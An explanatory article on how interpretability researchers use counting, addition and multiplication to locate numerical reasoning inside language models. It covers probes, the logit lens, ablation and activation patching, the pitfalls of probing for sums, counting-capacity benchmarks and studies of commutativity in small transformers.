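# Counting and Arithmetic as Tests of Where Language Models Do Numerical Reasoning

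## What does it mean to say where a model does arithmetic?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given "7 + 5 =", most current models continue with "12". Nobody programmed an addition routine into them, so they must have learned whatever procedure they use during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures by reading and altering what happens inside a network, and counting tasks, sums and products are among their standard test cases. They often ask where in the network the arithmetic happens.

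A report that "layer 20 does the addition" may mean that an observer can read the sum from layer 20, that the model fails without layer 20, or that layer 20 takes in two operands (the numbers to be added) and outputs their sum. Either of the first two can be true without the third, because a layer can hold a sum that an earlier layer computed, and a model can depend on a layer that only passes the operands along. The word "where" is also ambiguous, and explaining how requires describing the model's parts.

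### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a number. "7 + 5 =" is about four tokens, depending on how spaces are handled. Long numbers are often split into several tokens, which complicates experiments. For this reason, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) mostly uses integers up to 300.

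Each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in several models that come up below). The vector starts out as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. A layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the vector. In the notation of the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with some detail left out,

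$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Every layer only adds to it, so the final vector is the starting code plus everything the components added. This is why it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed.

The attention part consists of attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. One run through all of these steps is called a forward pass.

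An attention head at position $t$ reads only positions 1 to $t$, so the vector at the "7" in "7 + 5 =" cannot contain information about the 5 at any layer. The model can compute the sum at the "5" or at the "=", but it outputs the answer at the "=", so attention must move either the sum or the operands there. Layers also run in order, so nothing that layer 20 writes can reach layer 10 within the same forward pass.

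"Where" can mean depth (which layer), position (which token) or component (which head, MLP or single neuron). An answer in one sense doesn't settle the others. For example, an answer of "late layers" might hold only at the "=" token. Researchers studying components often look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit depends more on the task than on the input. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked either for the value or for the same expression spelled out in words. They found different circuits for the two instructions.

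### Four tools on one sum

Take "7 + 5 =" and a companion, "7 + 2 =".

The simplest way to look for the 12 is a linear probe. Researchers collect the vector $h$ at one layer and position for many addition problems, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ gives the sum. If the probe then outputs 12 for a "7 + 5 =" that was not used in fitting, the sum is recoverable from the vector at that layer and position. Papers differ on how much this shows. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) treats high probe accuracy as a sign that the answer is "already computed" there. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the intermediate digits of column addition, claims only that a linear boundary can recover those digits, and leaves open whether the model uses them. The narrower reading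 is right because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a vector may contain leftover information that no later layer uses, and a quantity may be computable from a vector without being encoded in it.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe on three-digit sums had low accuracy at all 26 layers of Gemma 2B IT, a small Google model. A probe that treats each digit as an angle on a circle did well on the same vectors, and so did a logistic probe, which picks a digit as a category. The vectors therefore encoded the digits, but in a form that the linear probe did not fit.

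The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector from a middle layer as if that layer were the last. If "12" ranks first at layer 20, the vector there already points towards the answer. But middle layers may store information in a different format from the one the output step expects. An answer may therefore be present before the lens shows it, so the layer where it first appears is a poor guide to when the model computed it. The lens also shows only which next token the vector makes most likely. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and fitted probes to its last-layer vectors. From a single vector, the probes could recover both the digit the model went on to write and the correct digit, which were not always the same. At that layer, the lens gives only the digit the model writes. Like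 a probe, the lens doesn't show whether the model uses the information it reveals.

Ablation intervenes on the model by overwriting a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to check whether the model still answers 12. If it doesn't, the component contributed something, but possibly something quite general, such as the information that the prompt is a sum. If the model does still answer 12, the component may still have helped produce that answer before it was ablated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which take over when a main head is removed; in one study they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing one direction from a vector while leaving the rest has the same problem, since a second copy of the number may remain elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle,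 "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Activation patching is more targeted, because it swaps in a meaningful value instead of a blank. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three forward passes. For the sums here:

1. Run "7 + 2 =" and save the vector at the "=" after some layer $L$.
2. Run "7 + 5 =" untouched and note the answer, 12.
3. Run "7 + 5 =" again, but after layer $L$ overwrite the vector at the "=" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

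The swap replaces the vector at the "=" in a run whose answer is 12 with the vector from a run whose answer is 9. Before the first layer, the swap changes nothing because the "=" has the same vector in both runs. After the last layer, the swap must change the answer to 9 because only the unembedding matrix remains. The answer flips somewhere in between, and the layer where it flips is the depth by which the "=" position has taken in whatever distinguishes the two sums.

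What has it taken in, though? The copied vector might contain a finished 9. It might equally contain a 7 and a 2 that a later MLP will combine. Stolfo and colleagues separated these cases with pairs that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operands should still have an effect when one swaps its output between the two prompts, and a component that carries only the result should have very little. (That comparison is how they came to place the result in fairly late MLPs at the last position.)

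The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that breaking a correct run tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that in "7 + 5 =", one head brings the first operand to the "=" and another head brings the second. If the spoiled run is "3 + 2 =", restoring only the first head gives 9 and restoring only the second gives 8, so neither is sufficient alone to produce 12. Breaking either head in the correct run changes the answer, so both are necessary. But if two heads both carried the 5, breaking just one would change nothing, and a researcher who only broke heads one at a time would miss them both.

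Patching also misses components that process only what the two prompts have in common. "7 + 5 =" and "7 + 2 =" share the 7 and the plus sign, so patching between them will not reveal the components that handle those. More generally, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the result holds only for the prompts in the experiment.

A subtler gap is that patching usually changes one site at a time, so it can miss interactions between sites. Suppose that swapping one head's output raises the score of the right answer, relative to a rival, by 0.5. That contribution might differ if another head upstream had changed too, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that one-at-a-time patching generally cannot tell whether it would. For idealised straight-line connections, and allowing for interactions up to the third power, such patching misses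 30.0% of the dimensions of the possible explanations with two sites and 71.4% with five. Changing both heads on one well-studied connection in the small model GPT-2 shifted the effect by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size, but this was a single case and did not involve arithmetic.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used both probes and patches to study addition. In LLaMA-2-7B, a probe could read the value of an operand at every position after it, including at ordinary words. When Mistral-7B was asked "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", replacing the layer 8 vector for the 6 with that of a 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Patching the words after the numbers had almost no effect, except at the last token. The probe and patching results come from different models, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but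 most likely the models encode the operands at many positions where the calculation doesn't use them.

### A trap that sums set for probes

Addition has a property that makes probing for its result unusually treacherous. Suppose a vector $h$ holds both operands, so that one set of weights reads off the first, $w_a \cdot h = a$, and another reads off the second, $w_b \cdot h = b$. Then

$$(w_a + w_b) \cdot h = a + b .$$

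If the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ each read out one operand exactly, then $w_a + w_b$ is a perfect linear probe for the sum even when the model has not added anything, because the probe does the addition. In "7 + 5 =", this can happen at the "=" as soon as attention has copied the 7 and the 5 there.

Asking the probe to pick the sum from a list of candidates, instead of outputting a value, does not help. The probe can give each candidate $s$ the score $2s(a+b) - s^2$, which is a linear function of $a+b$ for any fixed $s$. The candidate $s = a + b$ gets the highest score.

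Products are a safer target for a probe than sums, because no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals $ab$, but a linear formula can still approximate them. If $a$ and $b$ run over the digits 0 to 9, with all pairs equally frequent, the best linear formula is $4.5a + 4.5b - 20.25$, which accounts for 83% of the variance in $ab$. A probe for single-digit products that explains 80% of the variance is therefore no evidence of multiplication. The scale of the target matters too. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on $\log_2$ of each number, to cope with numbers of two to ten digits. On a logarithmic scale, a linear probe can recover a product from the logarithms of its operands, since $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$. Sums are no longer exactly linear, but $\log_2(a+b)$ never exceeds the logarithm of the larger operand by more than 1, so over such a wide range a probe can reach a high correlation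 even if the model has not added the numbers.

The last digit of a sum $a + b$ is a better target. Consider 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, which end in 0, and 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, which end in 5. If a vector holds the two operands separately, a linear probe's score for "0" minus its score for "5" is one amount that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$. The differences for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 then have the same total as those for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0. But to get all four sums right, the probe needs the first two differences to be positive and the other two to be negative, so the totals cannot be equal. A linear probe that gets all four right must therefore be using something in the vector that combines the operands.

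The usual controls guard against other errors. One, proposed by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is to fit the same probe to random labels, which it can learn only through its own capacity, and report how much better it does on the real ones. *Refit the Probe* includes a check of this kind on parity, whether a running count is odd or even. Probes fitted to the real labels scored at least 0.9997, while those fitted to shuffled labels stayed within 0.002 of chance. Another control is to hold some values out of the fitting. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), probes could usually recover the length of a list even when the model misreported it, but they failed on lengths outside the range used to fit them.

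Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, is adding the operands. The vector does encode both operands, so a probe with weights $w_a + w_b$ will outperform one trained on shuffled labels and will also work on pairs it wasn't trained on. Ruling this out requires comparing the probe with one that is given only the operands, or intervening on the model's activations.

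Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tried to measure how often a quantity can be decoded from a model's vectors but fails stricter tests. They took two-digit sums and products in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, listed 108 quantities that a schoolbook calculation might involve, such as digits, carries and partial products, and looked for each at five layers, at the final "=". Of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity, 89% were decodable. They then fitted a geometric shape to the vectors for each quantity and tested whether the shape came from that quantity or a related one. In 23 × 17, for instance, the final 1 of 391 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the 1 may be detecting the 21. The test gave a result in 1,330 cases, including variants with rescaled vectors. The shape belonged to the quantity itself in 19% of these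 cases, and 46 cases passed every test, including whether removing the shape affected the model's output.

Those 46 should not be taken as the number of real computations, because the method almost has to mark a quantity as borrowed when another on the list fully determines it, as happens with the answer digit of a correct multiplication. The lack of any visible connection between ownership and use is more telling. Removing the shape changed the output in 41% of the cases where the quantity owned it and in 42% of those where it did not.

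### Three senses of "ordered"

People often describe arithmetic as ordered reasoning, which can also mean several things. One is the order of the number words. A model can learn that "eight" follows "seven" the way a child learns the alphabet, without any idea of quantity.

A procedure that keeps a running total for [apple, banana, cherry] might hold 1 at the first item, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, building each total from the one before. A transformer need not count this way, since an attention head at the end of the list can attend to all the items at once. A head in one layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so each update that depends on the previous total needs at least one further layer. A 32-layer model that answers directly, without writing out steps, therefore cannot keep a strict one-at-a-time tally past about 32 items.

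Some steps must happen in sequence because one needs the other's result, as in (2 + 3) × 4, where the addition has to come first. The sum a + b + c + d may not require any particular order. A model could add one number at a time, or compute a + b and c + d in parallel and then add the results. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) concludes that models add one number at a time, because probe accuracy for b + c + d peaks at an earlier layer than accuracy for the whole sum. The objection above applies to this evidence too, because a probe will also recover b + c + d from a vector that holds b, c and d separately.

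A model that can state the order of operations may not follow it when it calculates. One task set by Kisako and colleagues asks for the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5". A model can answer "2 * 5" without multiplying anything.

When a model answers directly, it has to carry out steps that depend on one another in successive layers, because a forward pass has no other sequence. If the model writes down its intermediate results, each written token is fed back in at the first layer and processed in a new forward pass, so the steps can be ordered across the text instead of across the layers.

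## Why use counting, addition and multiplication as tests?

Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different, known answers. Arithmetic makes it easy to generate many such pairs. For example, "23 × 17 =" and "23 × 18 =" differ in one operand and have the answers 391 and 414. Suitable pairs are harder to find in ordinary language, because changing a word often changes the length of the sentence or leaves several reasonable continuations.

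New problems are easy to make. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so researchers can fit a probe on some pairs and test it on others that the model has almost certainly never seen. Each problem has one right answer, so scoring is simple. Researchers can also make problems harder by adding one item or one digit at a time until the model starts to fail.

Researchers can also compare a model's arithmetic with the methods people use on paper. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks textbook multiplication into small subtasks, such as multiplying two digits and adding the carry from the previous step. When a model writes these steps down, a reader can find the exact line where it goes wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79. It gets the partial products, 558 and 4,340, right, but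 adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

The textbook method can also mislead, because it suggests which quantities to look for inside a model that may be doing something else. Kumar and colleagues found that a probe can often decode those quantities anyway.

### From counting to multiplication

The three tasks form a ladder. Starting from $a + 0 = a$ and $a \times 0 = 0$, the usual definitions build addition out of counting and multiplication out of addition:

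$$a + (b+1) = (a+b)+1, \qquad a \times (b+1) = a \times b + a .$$

So 7 + 5 is five steps of one starting from 7, and 7 × 5 is five additions of 7 starting from 0.

Counting requires updating a running total for every item. You can add numbers written in digits without counting, using a table of the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. Adding two $n$-digit numbers takes $n$ column sums. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives $n^2$ partial products (16 for four-digit numbers) to add up.

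*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that failed at that last step. The model, which had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, added two numbers almost perfectly but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication in two training runs, even with written working. It usually got the single-digit products and the zeros right, then failed on the final line, where the format required it to add up to nine terms at once. For 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper concludes that a nine-term sum needs more depth than six layers provide. That may be true, but the failure doesn't prove it, because four rounds of pairwise addition are enough for nine terms, and training can fail to find a procedure that the layers could carry out.

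A model need not learn counting, addition and multiplication in that order. Children first learn the numbers up to about five one by one and then generalise to the rest, according to the research summarised in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024). A language model learns to predict text, which includes products such as "12 × 12 = 144", so it can learn products without being able to count very far. DeepSeek V3.2 is an extreme case. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that it gets 70.6% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found that, with reasoning switched off, the same model loses count of a row of repeated letters after 12.

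Models can also use a more advanced operation to avoid a simpler one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on problems that repeat the same addition $K$ times. Llama 3 8B failed from $K = 25$, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every $K$ tested from 5 to 300. According to the paper, Haiku succeeded because it replaced the whole chain with one multiplication.

### Counting until the model fails

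Dai and Fan use a very simple test. The prompt contains a string such as "a, a, a, a" and an instruction to return only the number of items, and the string gets longer until the model fails. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the May 2026 version of the study, calls the measure Stable Counting Capacity. That version used batches of 16 random lengths within 20% of a target, and a model passed if its average error was below 5% of the target. Their supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, gives Claude Opus 4 a capacity of 2,176 on this criterion. At that length, the criterion allows an average error of more than 100.

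The revised study accepts only exact answers. It tries each length once, starting from 1, and sets the capacity at the length where accuracy falls below 50%. Claude Opus 4's capacity drops to 580, or 627 with reasoning switched on, and 627 is still the highest of the 205 models tested. The median is 50. Some scans stopped because the model reached its output limit, but all the others ended with the model losing count. Accuracy typically falls abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth the size of the capacity.

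Dai and Fan argue that counting identical items is a minimal test of whether a model can keep track of something that changes at every step and can't be read off any single step. Counting needs no knowledge, and because the items are all alike, a model that makes a note partway through can't tell which item it had reached. They say this is why reasoning helped so little. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with it on. Models do much better when the input has landmarks. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a counting capacity of 89, could keep a running total through a list of at least 320 written increases and decreases.

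That contrast is also a reason not to use the test as a measure of arithmetic. Sonnet 5 can evidently update a total hundreds of times, so much of its difficulty may lie in keeping its place among identical items, which ordinary sums seldom require. Dai and Fan checked this by asking for an exact copy of the string, with no counting. Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items correctly and then began to duplicate material. Since 448 is five times its counting capacity, losing its place probably doesn't fully explain its difficulty with counting.

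The capacity also depends on punctuation. Sonnet 5 counts to 89 when commas separate the letters and to 19 when section signs (§) do. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between formats accounted for 6%. The ranking of models is therefore fairly stable across formats, but a figure like 89 applies only to a specific model and format.

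The May version concluded that models count with a limited stock of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and that they don't follow rules reliably in general. The more cautious revision reports that capacity correlates with how long a task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, even after controlling for general capability (a correlation of 0.74 across 24 models). But it says nobody has shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

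Patching is harder to use with counting than with most sums and products because an extra item makes the prompt longer, so the positions in the two runs no longer match. In the May version, Dai and Fan stretched or compressed the saved vectors by interpolation to fit the other prompt. Replacing an item with a distractor, such as a "b" among the a's, avoids the mismatch because it changes the count but not the length.

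### Tokens, memory and familiar answers

A model that reads "strawberry" as two or three tokens never receives its letters separately, so asking it to count the r's partly tests whether it knows the spelling. Tokenisation also affects arithmetic tests. One tokeniser may split 5678 into four digits and another into "567" and "8", and in both cases patching a single token replaces only part of the operand.

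However, tokenisation doesn't explain all counting errors. In Dai and Fan's data, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation in a model's capacity across formats. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) controlled for tokenisation and used lists of clearly separated items without duplicates, but accuracy still depended on the kind of thing the model was counting.

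Memorisation is a more serious worry for small sums. "7 + 5 = 12" is all over the internet, so a right answer isn't evidence that the model calculated it. Rare operands help, because no model can have stored the answers to all 81 million four-digit sums. But a model could still recall the pieces, such as 8 + 4 = 12 within a longer sum. An unusual base makes those pieces less familiar while keeping the column method. In base 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 12, meaning one seven and two ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tests addition and multiplication in both base 7 and base 10.

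Another remedy is to replace the digits with words, though this can introduce a new confound. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary from symbols to words and then a sum written in those words. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognised that they had a sum to do, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek r1 sometimes answered the question about France instead. The study used only five different sums, so it gives little evidence of how common the error is, but it shows that a disguised sum tests more than addition. Number words such as "seven" avoid the misleading sentence, although models have often seen "seven plus five" too.

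Some answers are also more familiar than others. Models that have lost count tend to answer with round numbers, and a model that always answers 100 will be right whenever the count is 100. Researchers can correct for this by using each answer equally often. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes to identify sums from neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, with 400 examples of each.

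An answer that takes several tokens tests writing as well as calculation. If a model writes 6912 one digit at a time, the calculation may be spread over four forward passes, and a wrong digit may come from either the arithmetic or the writing. Experimenters often avoid this by choosing answers that fit in one token. For instance, Yan's logit-lens experiment uses sums below 1,000, which Llama 3 writes as a single token.

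Changing the output format is another way to test whether an error arises before the model writes its answer or while it writes it. Past its counting limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often answers exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan found that it did so in 32 of 47 errors when writing ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 when writing words and 42 of 58 when writing digits separated by spaces. Because the mistake is common in all three formats, it therefore arises before the model writes its final answer, though it could arise in the reasoning text that comes first.

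### What strong models can already do

A test of direct answers has to prevent models from writing out their working, because they often do so even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared 29 open-weight models on a set of mathematics problems and ranked them by how much written reasoning helped. Forcing an immediate answer, instead of just requesting one, reversed the order of 84 pairs of models in that ranking.

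Baherwani and colleagues tested models on 1,000 problems per task with reasoning off. Where the provider allowed it, they also began the model's reply with "Answer:". The table lists some of their July 2026 results alongside the counting capacities that Dai and Fan measured, also with reasoning off.

| Model | Repeated letters counted | Four-digit multiplication | Five to seven nested operations |
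|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72 | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Models that count further are evidently not much better at multiplication. Across the 13 models in both studies, the rank correlation between the two abilities is only about 0.2. The comparison is rough because Baherwani and colleagues could not control how each provider ran its model, and the GPT and Opus 4.6 services did not let them write the start of the model's reply. Still, we would not expect the results for DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 if multiplication in these models depended on counting.

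Models count ordinary short lists much more easily than rows of identical letters. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items without error. Writing out the steps helps with lists because the items differ. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the list-counting errors they studied disappeared when they forced the model to enumerate the items. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to list up to ten records scattered through a passage of about 10,000 tokens and then give the total. It got both right on 297 of 300 inputs.

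Written reasoning also greatly improves scores on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems. A calculator or code interpreter does the calculation exactly, so the model only has to pass on the right input. That is easy for a few short numbers but not for several hundred identical letters, as the copying test showed.

Sums and products of moderate size therefore no longer reveal much about how able the best models are, but they are still useful for finding where a calculation happens. A high score helps here, because a model that can't add has no working addition procedure to find. Yan chose Llama-3-8B-Instruct because it got 97.29% of sums with one to six digits right, compared with 60.61% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Failures can also help if the researcher can see how far the calculation got. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could still read the count from the activations of two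 models with about 30 billion parameters when the models answered wrongly, which suggests that the models failed at turning the count into an answer. This work requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can do it on Llama or Qwen but not on GPT-5.5.

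## What does commutativity predict, and does it hold?

An operation is commutative if swapping its operands never changes the result. Addition and multiplication are commutative: $a + b = b + a$ and $a \times b = b \times a$. Subtraction is not, since 7 − 5 is 2 but 5 − 7 is −2.

If a model adds correctly, commutativity requires only that it give the same answer to "7 + 5 =" and "5 + 7 =". The law has no bearing on whether the model's layers can be reordered. But it does allow some simplifications inside the model, which researchers can look for.

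### What the law permits

Let $u(a)$ be the model's vector for the number $a$. Before doing any arithmetic, a model could add its operands' vectors to get $u(a) + u(b)$. This vector is the same for both orders, which loses information needed for subtraction but not for addition. Anything later layers compute from this vector alone is also the same for both orders. We might therefore expect the vectors at the "=" in "7 + 5 =" and "5 + 7 =" to differ only in early layers, if at all, and to coincide once the model has combined the operands.

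The law also saves storage. A table of sums for the numbers 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries if it lists both orders. Without the duplicates, it has 5,050 entries (4,950 pairs of different numbers and 100 doubles). The model also needs fewer training examples, because training on 23 + 48 = 71 in effect also teaches it 48 + 23.

A model does not have to work this way. It could store all 10,000 entries, or use one set of neurons when the larger number comes first and another when it comes second. It would then answer both orders correctly by two separate routes, and we could not tell this from its answers alone. Adding by rotating around a circle is also commutative, so pooling is not the only symmetric design.

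Different answers to the two orders are more informative than matching answers. If the vectors at the "=" are the same for both orders and the answer depends on nothing else, the direct answers must also be the same. So a model that directly answers 12 to one order and 13 to the other, with no randomness in how it picks tokens, has not pooled its operands completely.

Matching vectors for the two orders don't show where the addition happens. The pooled vector $u(7) + u(5)$ is the same in both orders before the model has computed 12, and the model could use the same vector to compute 7 × 5. Locating the sum itself requires pairs of problems with the same result but different operands, like those Stolfo and colleagues used.

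### What helps and hinders symmetry in a transformer

An attention head at the "=" outputs a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is what the head reads from position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives to that position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the model has no position information, a head in the first layer gives the same output for "7 + 5 =" and "5 + 7 =". A one-layer transformer of this kind gets commutativity for free.

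With more than one layer, the symmetry is no longer guaranteed. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the second operand's vector (the 5 in "7 + 5 =", the 7 in "5 + 7 =") can contain information about the other operand. From the second layer on, a head at the "=" may therefore read different vectors for the two orders, even without position information.

Language models also need position information for other reasons. If each digit is a token, 12 + 34 and 21 + 34 contain the same tokens but have different sums, so the model has to track the order of digits within each number. It can ignore only the order of the two numbers, and only in addition and multiplication, since 34 − 12 and 12 − 34 differ.

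Small transformers seem to learn symmetric operations more easily. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained them on arithmetic modulo a fixed number $n$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $n$, so that 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Symmetric operations such as $x + y$ and $x^2 + xy + y^2$ tended to need less training data than similar asymmetric ones such as $x - y$ and $x^2 + xy + y^2 + x$. Power and colleagues suggest that the architecture may partly explain this, because a transformer can learn a symmetric function by ignoring the positions of $x$ and $y$.

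### Why subtraction is the natural control

"7 − 5 =" has the same operands as "7 + 5 =" in the same places, and the column method is nearly the same, with borrowing instead of carrying. The main difference is that order matters in subtraction. If the model's vectors for the two orders converge after a plus sign but not after a minus sign, its treatment of order depends on the operator. If they are equally similar after both signs, the similarity may just reflect the shared operands.

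The control works only if it includes both orders, because the size of the difference, $|a - b|$, is symmetric and only the sign depends on the order. Zhu and colleagues found that their probes behaved much the same on subtraction as on addition, but they used only problems with $a > b$. A model could solve these by subtracting the smaller number from the larger, without recording which came first.

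Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested both operand orders on eight base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. OLMo-2-32B got over 99% of additions right but only about 56% of subtractions. For $a - b$ with $a < b$, it was right 13.65% of the time, or 96.55% if missing minus signs are ignored. A model that had discarded the order of the operands would also get the size of the difference right but miss the sign.

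But probing suggests that models still encode the order of the two numbers. Linear probes on the last layer of three other models, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, predicted the sign of the answer with over 99% accuracy. Jobanputra and colleagues infer that the models represent the sign internally but fail to write it. However, a linear probe can do the subtraction itself, so the results show only that the order can be recovered from the vectors.

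The models had the same trouble with $-b + a$, which suggests a difficulty with negative answers in general. Versions trained to follow instructions got between 88% and 100% of the negative cases right, but they could write up to 500 tokens, while the base models could write only 20. Arithmetic modulo $n$ avoids the problem because its answers are never negative.

### Does one order teach the other?

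If a model exploits commutativity as it learns, then seeing $b + a$ should teach it little once it has seen $a + b$. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) give good evidence of this in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. When they chose that half at random, the model eventually got nearly all the other sums right. When they kept $a + b$ and $b + a$ on the same side of the split, it never did so in ten runs, despite having about the same number of training examples.

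The two splits differ in how many pairs appear in training in at least one order. A random half includes about 75% of pairs, since both orders are missing for about a quarter of them. The symmetric split includes 50%. Tian and colleagues varied this share in two ways. When they changed the size of a random training set, the model failed with 64% of pairs included and succeeded with 70%. When they kept the size fixed and separated the two orders of more pairs, it failed with 65% included and succeeded with 68%. The share of pairs included in either order thus predicts success much better than the number of training examples, which is what we would expect if the model treats $a + b$ and $b + a$ as nearly the same example.

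However, the model must learn more than swapping. When it is trained on a random half of the pairs, about a quarter of all pairs are missing in both orders, and it gets nearly all of those right too.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that models generalise because they learn the symmetry. During training, they measured how much a model's predictions for related problems, such as $a + b$ and $b + a$, disagreed. Test accuracy rose as the disagreement fell. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model that gets every sum right necessarily gives the same answer for both orders. When they added a penalty for disagreement, models generalised sooner. But such a penalty passes the answer for $a + b$ on to $b + a$ during training, so the result shows that the symmetry is useful to a model without showing that ordinary training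 depends on it.

### Learning the law without the arithmetic

Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, separated knowledge of commutativity from the ability to calculate. They trained GPT-2 from scratch to answer six-term sums directly, modulo 7, 11 and 13. For the commutativity test, the model trained on sums in one order and was tested on the same numbers in other orders. For example, the training set contained 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3 (modulo 7), and the test set contained 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6.

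A model could pass this test by calculating the reordered sum from scratch. So Chang and colleagues invented an operator, ⊕, that assigns each collection of numbers a randomly chosen symbol, which is the same for every ordering. Because the symbol can't be calculated from the numbers, the model can get it right only by treating the reordered numbers as the collection it has already seen.

The model could also pass by ignoring order. To prevent this, they trained the same model on three operators for which order matters. ◁ returns the first number, ▷ returns the last, and ⊖ counts how many times you reach zero when stepping around the circle of numbers from each term to the next.

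With enough data, the model scored over 99% on every test. The ◁ and ▷ tests were the easiest, and reordering was the hardest, needing 10,000 to 20,000 examples for each of + and ⊕. With 3,000 examples modulo 7, the model got the whole training set right but did poorly on new orderings, so this transformer needed more data to learn commutativity.

Because order doesn't affect the answer, the model had answers to remember for only 462 collections of nonzero numbers modulo 7 and 12,376 modulo 13. Chang and colleagues point out that even the larger training sets cover few of the possible sequences, of which there are 46,656 without zeros modulo 7 and nearly 3 million modulo 13. That comparison overstates the model's achievement because it counts different orderings of the same numbers separately.

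The model did no better on + than on ⊕. If it had been calculating, + should have been easier, so it is reasonable to conclude that these models relied on commutativity. The paper also suggests that a language model can't learn to calculate with numbers whose values its input doesn't specify. Tian and colleagues' model is a counterexample, because its number tokens were also arbitrary and it still answered sums it had not seen in either order.

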